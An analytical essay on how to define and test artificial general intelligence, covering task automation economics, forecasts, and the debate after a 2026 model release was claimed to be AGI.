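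Most people have never been taught about traffic breaks, in which police cars weave across a freeway with their lights on. A driver who meets one for the first time can still work out that the police don't want anyone to overtake. That inference depends on knowing about police and why somebody might want an empty road, knowledge that has little to do with steering. Generality is valuable in a job because nobody can list in advance every situation in which the worker will need it.

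Rare situations also come up far more often for a fleet than for a person. Suppose a certain kind of road closure appears once every 100,000 miles. An American who drives 13,500 miles a year would encounter it about once in seven years. If Waymo's half a million weekly rides average five miles each, its cars would encounter it 25 times a week. The company can learn from each case and send the correction to every car, which no group of human drivers could do. Until it does, every car has the same fault, so a regulator has good reason to restrict them all at once.

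The crash comparison also misses this weakness, because a car that drives between the cones and stops safely adds nothing to the injury statistics, even though the workers behind those cones were in danger. Waymo can be much safer than people on average and still do things that would get a human driver fired.

Waymo may not need a more general system to stay in business. It can keep its cars off freeways, call an agent more often, or adapt its software to one kind of construction zone at a time. Each option has drawbacks, which are greatest for longer trips, such as those to an airport. A more general system would let Waymo accept more of the trips people want.

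### The tenth step

Economists often treat a job as a bundle of tasks. If a machine takes over some of them, the effect on the worker depends on how much the customer still needs the rest.

Suppose a job has ten steps that take an hour each, and a customer pays $400 for the finished result. A worker who does all ten earns $40 an hour. If software took over nine of the steps for $10 in total, the worker would need only one hour per job and, at the old price, would earn $390 for that hour.

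The old price won't last, because the same workers can now supply ten times as much. If competition brings it down to $100, the worker still earns $90 an hour, more than twice as much as before, and the customer saves $300. How many workers keep their jobs depends on demand. All of them are still needed if customers buy ten times as many results, but only 40% are needed if customers buy four times as many.

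Automation also makes quality in the last step more important. Suppose a job has ten steps, a mistake in any step ruins the result, and people get each of the first nine right 95% of the time. They then get all nine right in 63% of jobs, so improving the tenth step from 90% to 99% raises the share of good results by less than six percentage points. If software does the nine steps with 99.9% reliability, the same improvement raises the share by almost nine points, because an earlier mistake is much less likely to have ruined the result. The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of wages on this idea in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

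The protection ends when a machine can do the tenth step well enough for the customer. If software does that step for $5, nobody will pay a person $90 for it, and the worker's earnings fall from their highest point to almost nothing. Rising pay in an occupation is therefore poor evidence that it is safe from automation.

Workers can also lose out before that. If almost anybody can do the remaining step, competition will push down the pay for it, even if the step is essential. Customers also sometimes decide they don't need the remaining step, as taxi passengers did with conversation and help with luggage. On many freelance projects the client wants only a finished file, so once AI can produce a good one, the client has little reason to hire a freelancer.

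Radiologists still do several steps that would be hard to automate together, including advising surgeons and, for some, performing procedures. Their legal duty to sign reports is less secure, because lawmakers could abolish it without any advance in AI.

AI may make it harder for beginners to learn, even if it causes no problems for experts. Jones (2026) worries in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that AI will absorb the routine work on which newcomers used to learn. Xiao Wenbo, who heads radiology at the Zhejiang hospital, told 新智元 that young doctors write nearly senior-level reports with RADAR's help but go back to their old level without it. She wants them to read each scan themselves before looking at the AI's answer. This is sensible, but it gives up much of the time that the AI would save.

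### Robots and physical work

Jones's main concern is a shortage of radiologic technologists, the people who operate the scanners. The San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920, roughly 600 fewer than a labor market of its size would normally have, and their median pay is about $142,000. An aging population explains much of the demand. But if AI makes reading scans cheaper and doctors order more of them, hospitals will need even more technologists. Image-reading software can't help a technologist move a frightened patient with a broken hip onto a table without making the injury worse, or get the hip into exactly the right position.

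In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot for the home, with the first deliveries planned for 2026. If an owner wants a chore done that NEO doesn't know, a 1X employee can control the robot remotely. A person is still doing the work in those cases, so the robot hasn't replaced a worker. Remote control does give the company recordings for training the robot, which are valuable because the internet has plenty of text but very little data on physical skills such as how hard to grip a wet glass. Physical work also requires a sense of touch, strength that is safe around children, and some way to recover from mistakes. A coding agent can rerun a failed program in seconds, but a robot can't undo dropping a patient. Factories are easier because the owner can fix the layout and keep people out of the way. A robot taking Wozniak's coffee test would have neither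 advantage, because it would have to make coffee in an unfamiliar home.

### All tasks or all occupations

Hinton predicted that AI would master a task, and the advice to stop training radiologists was based on the assumption that this would end the occupation. Researchers who forecast AI's progress seem to distinguish mastering a task from ending an occupation much more sharply, though not very consistently.

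In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations.

A gap of 69 years is hard to justify, because a machine that could do every task in an occupation could presumably do the occupation. The questions were about feasibility, so slow adoption and legal barriers shouldn't explain the gap. Perhaps people took "task" to mean something short and well defined, like reading a scan, but thought of a surgeon when they read "occupation". Grace and colleagues also had the group asked about occupations consider several specific jobs first, which may have reminded them how much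 each involves. A forecast that moves by decades when the wording changes is weak evidence about the date. Both forecasts are also old, from when GPT-4 was the leading model.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a newer and more precise question: when would AI outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation? Among forecasts that assumed this would happen this century, the median was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, June 2026).

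These dates are compatible with Shane Legg's 65% chance of minimal AGI before 2028, even though they are much later, because the standards differ. Legg's standard is what most people can do, while the institute's requires AI to beat excellent lawyers, accountants and managers in every such occupation, so a single profession where AI lags could delay the date by years. The institute's standard leaves out physical work, which makes it easier to meet but means the forecast doesn't apply to roofers, nurses or the technologists who run the scanners. The forecasters also answered before the large gains on paid projects in the second half of 2026, which would probably lead some of them to choose earlier dates.

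## The claim in September 2026 that AGI had arrived

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that in his view AGI was already here. Three months earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had published its panel's forecasts, which gave distant dates for AGI.

Brockman hedged the claim from the start. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler reports that he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the press briefing and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes him as adding, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he left readers to decide whether Astra qualified. Huxiu reports that when a reporter asked whether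 this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft contract and was now more of a mission or spiritual concept. Android Authority notes that OpenAI did not officially call Astra AGI. The claim was therefore one executive's opinion, though he knew the model far better than most of his critics did.

On a podcast before the launch, his own chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", and said that declaring its arrival would have no significance. He also suggested that AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society.

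Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was less cautious and posted on Sunday, September 6, that AGI had arrived with Astra. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counts this as his third such declaration. In March, Huang had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI meant the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but he didn't mention that standard in his September post. The psychologist Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. He plainly did, because OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. Brockman had one too, because OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. An incentive is a good reason to ask for a test, though it doesn't make a claim false. The AGI Society found that neither man had named a test.

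### Using a computer as a person does

Brockman emphasized computer use, in which the model works from pictures of the screen and replies with clicks and typing. Before this worked well, engineers had to write a connector for each program they wanted an agent to use. A firm with an old stock-control program that had no connector could not easily give that work to an agent. Brockman told reporters that connectors had held the industry back.

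*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Brockman thought computer use could mark the start of the AGI era. He had once expected AGI to come in one big moment, but now thought it had come in bits and pieces. Computer use is a sensible place to look for generality, because a model that can operate any program made for people can at least attempt most office work. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) lists tasks OpenAI said Astra could do, including laying out a circuit board, building a 3D city and drafting a tax return from a wage statement. Each involves specialist software that a person would need time to learn.

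But an AI that can open every program may still be unable to do the work in it. According to OpenAI's figures, collected by the AGI Society, Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of complex professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which Huxiu describes as closer to real office processes. These scores, like its 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, are much lower than its mathematics results, so the claim that Astra was general rested on one of its less reliable abilities.

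Such scores can hide how much supervision a model needs. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, tested the previous model, GPT-5.6, by asking it to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. He told Fortune that it finished the job, but that he spent three hours "babysitting it". A benchmark would probably have recorded a success, although the model did not replace Halperin on the task.

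OpenAI says Astra is better than earlier models at filling routine gaps in instructions, and that it asks questions when the answer could change the result. If so, it has improved at a part of office work that GDPval doesn't test, because GDPval's requests are complete. LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the outside testers Artificial Analysis and Vals AI saw no major overall advance at launch, but found that Astra was strong at agentic programming and hallucinated much less.

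### Which tests had results

On September 10 the AGI Society compared the public evidence about Astra with tests that researchers had proposed for general intelligence. Astra itself had results on some of these tests. For others, the only evidence came from earlier GPT models, and some proposed dimensions of general intelligence had no direct evaluation.

The most relevant direct result came from ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize ran itself. But ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", The Next Web reports. Most of the other direct results were OpenAI's own, and some changed on launch day. Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found changes to five figures, including Astra's hallucination rate, which went from 4.2% to 2% and back.

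The evidence from earlier models concerned Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test. Astra could probably also pass for a person in conversation, since GPT-4.5 did so in 2025. The Lovelace test requires a machine to produce something that its designers cannot explain from the way they built it. This was a demanding standard for programs that people wrote line by line. But nobody can trace in detail how a large neural network arrives at a particular sentence, so on a loose reading a language model passes whenever it writes a poem.

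The older proposals in the comparison also include Wozniak's coffee test, Nilsson's employment test and the Robot Student Test, in which a robot takes university classes alongside people. These come closer to measuring substitution, but they are slow and expensive to run, and two of them need a body. Most of the tests with results were ones a laboratory can run on a server in a few days.

The AGI Society also distinguishes what Astra can do from what OpenAI's systems can do together. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. A more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra put it into a form that a computer could check. The proof is strong evidence of what AI could do in September 2026, but Astra deserves credit only for putting it into that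 form.

### Ten tasks and a bet

One of the proposals was already the subject of a bet. On December 30, 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, listed ten tasks and agreed that an AI able to do eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. They set out the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

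Ten completely separate systems would not count, though the rules allow some tailoring to each task. A panel of judges decides what is technically feasible at a modest cost, which the two men put at about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks per task. A success therefore doesn't have to be a commercial product. The two men excluded physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that advances in robotics would not decide the bet.

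The judges have not ruled on any of the tasks, so the last column is an estimate based on what AI had done by December 2026.

| Task | Where AI stands |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers | Unclear; knowing when to laugh is the hardest part to test |
| Answer questions about a new novel's plot, characters and motives | Probably met, since a whole novel fits in a model's input |
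| Write obituaries of New York Times quality without obvious hallucinations | Plausible if the model checks its sources |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Met for small turn-based games, unclear for fast 3D ones |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Probably met, since software can check that each case exists |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Not shown |
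| Write Pulitzer-caliber fiction and non-fiction | Not shown |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | Not shown |
| Make a paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber discovery | The Navier–Stokes proof is a strong candidate |
| Turn proofs from the literature into a form a computer can check | Very probably met |

On the day of Astra's launch, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Within days, that became hard to defend for the last task. A clarification to the bet requires the AI to convert 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, all correctly. Nobody seems to have run exactly that test, but a system that can formalize a solution to Navier–Stokes should manage most ordinary papers. The discovery task is more debatable, since it requires "little or no human involvement" and the judges would have to decide whether a proof shifts a paradigm.

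The word "reliably" makes the code task much harder than it looks. If a model averaged one randomly scattered bug per 10,000 lines, only about 37% of its 10,000-line programs would be bug-free. To write a bug-free program of that length nine times in ten, it would have to average one bug in about 95,000 lines. A model can find many of its own bugs by testing, but testing rarely proves that none are left, particularly when a non-expert customer has described the program loosely.

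The threshold of eight is also hard to reach. Marcus and Brundage say that four of the tasks suit ordinary adults, two need experts and four push the most proficient humans to their limits, so a system that could do only the adult and expert tasks would score six. If AI fails at both books and screenplays, it has to succeed at all the other eight tasks, including the code and the film. On present evidence Marcus could still win the bet, even though AI has advanced enormously since he made it. Forecasters in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him an 83% chance in January 2025, but that figure is now far too old to be useful.

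Fortune presents the list as making the "well-educated adult" standard concrete, but hardly any well-educated adult can write an Oscar-caliber screenplay, and probably nobody alive could do eight of the ten tasks. The list also omits much of what ordinary workers do, such as keeping track of a client's wishes from month to month. A system could therefore fail the test and still replace many people, or pass it and still do ordinary work such as bookkeeping poorly.

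### The case that AGI was already here

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived. Musser explains their reasoning in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. A language model trains on one narrow task, predicting the next word, but doing this well requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. Models at the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains much broader abilities.

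Brain damage can leave people unable to speak or understand words but still able to play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning, and that they can now use other software where they are weak.

The breadth of language models is a good argument that they are general in a way that chess programs never were, but it doesn't support the claim that AGI arrived in September 2026. If breadth is enough, the early chatbots were already AGI, and Astra only raised the level of capability.

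Writing in Nature in 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks defend a similar conclusion. They argue that people count as generally intelligent even though no one, including Einstein, is an expert in every field or free from elementary mistakes, so critics should not demand these things of a machine.

This objection is right about the Marcus-Brundage list, but it is weaker against a critic who points to things that nearly everyone can do. A surgeon who can't speak Korean has an ordinary gap in knowledge and could take lessons, but one who forgot every patient overnight would have a disability that surgical skill couldn't make up for. Many complaints about language models are about missing abilities that nearly everyone has, and Shane Legg's standard of minimal AGI likewise requires only the cognitive tasks that most people can do.

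The consultancy Forrester also says that AGI has arrived, but uses a much weaker definition. In Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, the first of four stages is an AI that works within a specific domain under close supervision and can spot gaps in its knowledge but not reliably fill them. Google DeepMind's "Competent AGI" has to match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. A manager who reads that competent AGI has arrived could reasonably expect a system that meets DeepMind's definition and buy one that needs close supervision.

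### What the critics think is missing

Marcus mainly questioned how robust Astra's abilities were. He accepted that the model was an advance, and was pleased that it seemed to build explicit symbolic descriptions of the ARC games, since he had argued for such methods for years. But he doubted that it would do as well in open-ended work.

Huxiu mentions a San Francisco shop that an AI ran by itself. The shop lost $62,000 in its first four months, and the AI fell behind on the rent and approved employees' leave requests too readily. Paying the rent on time is not a difficult part of running a business, and a person with far less knowledge than a language model would normally manage it. A single shop proves little, though, and plenty of human shopkeepers also lose money in their first months.

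Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness objects to how much text a language model needs for training. He thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a human brain and would learn more from less data. A person reading for two hours a day at 250 words a minute covers about 220 million words in 20 years. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, roughly a thousand times as much, and later models have trained on more.

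By the time an employer uses the model, though, the developer has already trained it on that text and paid for the training. What matters to the employer is how much practice the model needs with a new task. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it can need very little, at least in small games with fixed rules. Bach's objection is therefore stronger as a claim about what intelligence is than about what Astra can do.

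Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularize the term AGI, has used Astra and says it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself. He thinks it still lacks a creative spark. That is now hard to defend as a claim about AI in general, because a person who solved the Navier–Stokes problem would get credit for creativity. Goertzel may mean something narrower, such as deciding which questions are worth asking. At OpenAI, people still do most of that.

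Two Australian researchers responded to Brockman in Information Age. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney criticized the definitions of AGI. She argued that "economically valuable work" contains a judgment about what matters, because wages and institutions determine what a society rewards. She also said that "generally smarter than humans" doesn't specify which humans or at what. *Unsocial Intelligence* similarly argues that AGI definitions in general present choices about values as technical matters.

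Johnson does not believe Astra is AGI, because no definition of AGI is stable enough to support that judgment. But the lack of a stable definition equally undermines the claim that Astra is not AGI. Walsh's objection is more useful because it could be proved wrong.

### Whether anything changes at the threshold

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had argued in a 2025 essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, that whether AGI has arrived hardly matters. They saw no level of ability at which large effects suddenly begin, because companies have to turn a model into products, workers have to learn to use them, and firms have to reorganize around them, all of which takes years. They contrasted AGI with the first nuclear weapon, which had unmistakably worked and had immediate consequences. A declaration of AGI gives a business or a government no particular reason to change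 its behavior immediately.

Altman's remark that a declaration would have no significance is close to this view, though he also expects a "continuous ramp" toward superintelligence. Huxiu reports that OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy likewise expects AGI to blend into existing growth so smoothly that nobody will be able to find a change in the growth curve afterward.

Markets reacted to Huang's post roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the first trading day after it. Shares in the computing company CoreWeave rose 15%, but an analyst told Fortune that investors were rewarding companies tied to OpenAI because OpenAI had the best model again. Share prices are a poor test of whether AGI has arrived, since they depend on competition as well as on what the models can do.

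Halperin prefers to watch real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and companies that expect rapid growth want to borrow more, so both push rates up. As a rule of thumb, he says each extra percentage point of expected growth should add about a point to real rates. If investors came to expect growth of 10% a year instead of 2%, real rates should rise by around eight points.

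Real rates have risen by three or four percentage points since 2021. Halperin attributes some of this to spending on data centers, but Astra's release added very little. He also cites a paper by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, which found that long-term Treasury yields have fallen by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average around major model releases. Yields may have fallen because investors had expected more from those models. Investors may also be wrong about AI, as they have been about other technologies, so their small reaction to Astra shows only that they did not believe a transformation was near.

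Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that there is no single threshold for the whole economy. Individual jobs can still have their own thresholds, such as the point at which a client no longer has to check every floor plan. AI research is the most important possible exception, because a system that could do all of it might speed up its own improvement without waiting for other industries to reorganize.

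### Disputes about words and disputes about facts

Several of these disagreements would remain even if everyone had the same evidence. Agüera y Arcas and Marcus could watch Astra succeed and fail at the same hundred tasks and still differ about whether it is AGI, because one asks mainly for breadth and the other also for reliability. Bach could agree with OpenAI about the size of Astra's training data and still think that size disqualifies the model as AGI. Whether AGI must include physical work is also a question of definition. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* recalls that in 1970 Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, tell a joke and grease a car, of which language models do the first two.

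Other disagreements are about what the systems can do or what effects they will have, and people could settle each one by observation.

| Disputed claim | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| The best models can do office work on a computer without supervision | Give a model and temporary workers the same jobs in the same software, with nobody helping, and let managers judge the results without knowing who did them |
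| An eight-year-old can do simple mental tasks that Astra can't | Have testers spend months looking for such tasks, and give each one to children as well |
| Models need far more practice than people to learn something new | Teach both a program released after the model's training, then test them at once and again a month later |
| AI lacks creativity | Have experts judge unsigned screenplays by AI and by professionals; in science, also record who chose the problem |
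| AGI will bring no sudden economic change | Watch whether growth in output per worker jumps within a few years of models passing the first test |

The first test would need several hundred jobs. If the temporary workers did acceptable work 90% of the time and the model 85%, a trial with 100 jobs each could easily show no clear difference or put the model ahead. The closest published evidence, Hong's trial of six models on Epoch AI's own work, goes against the claim for now.

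Part of the third test already exists in simulation. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a trial in which language models control a humanoid robot through ten household and industrial tasks. A model practices each task five times and can keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then has to do the task in ten new scenes, with different rooms and lighting. To compare its learning with a person's, the testers would also need to give people the same controls and five attempts, and test everyone again a month later.
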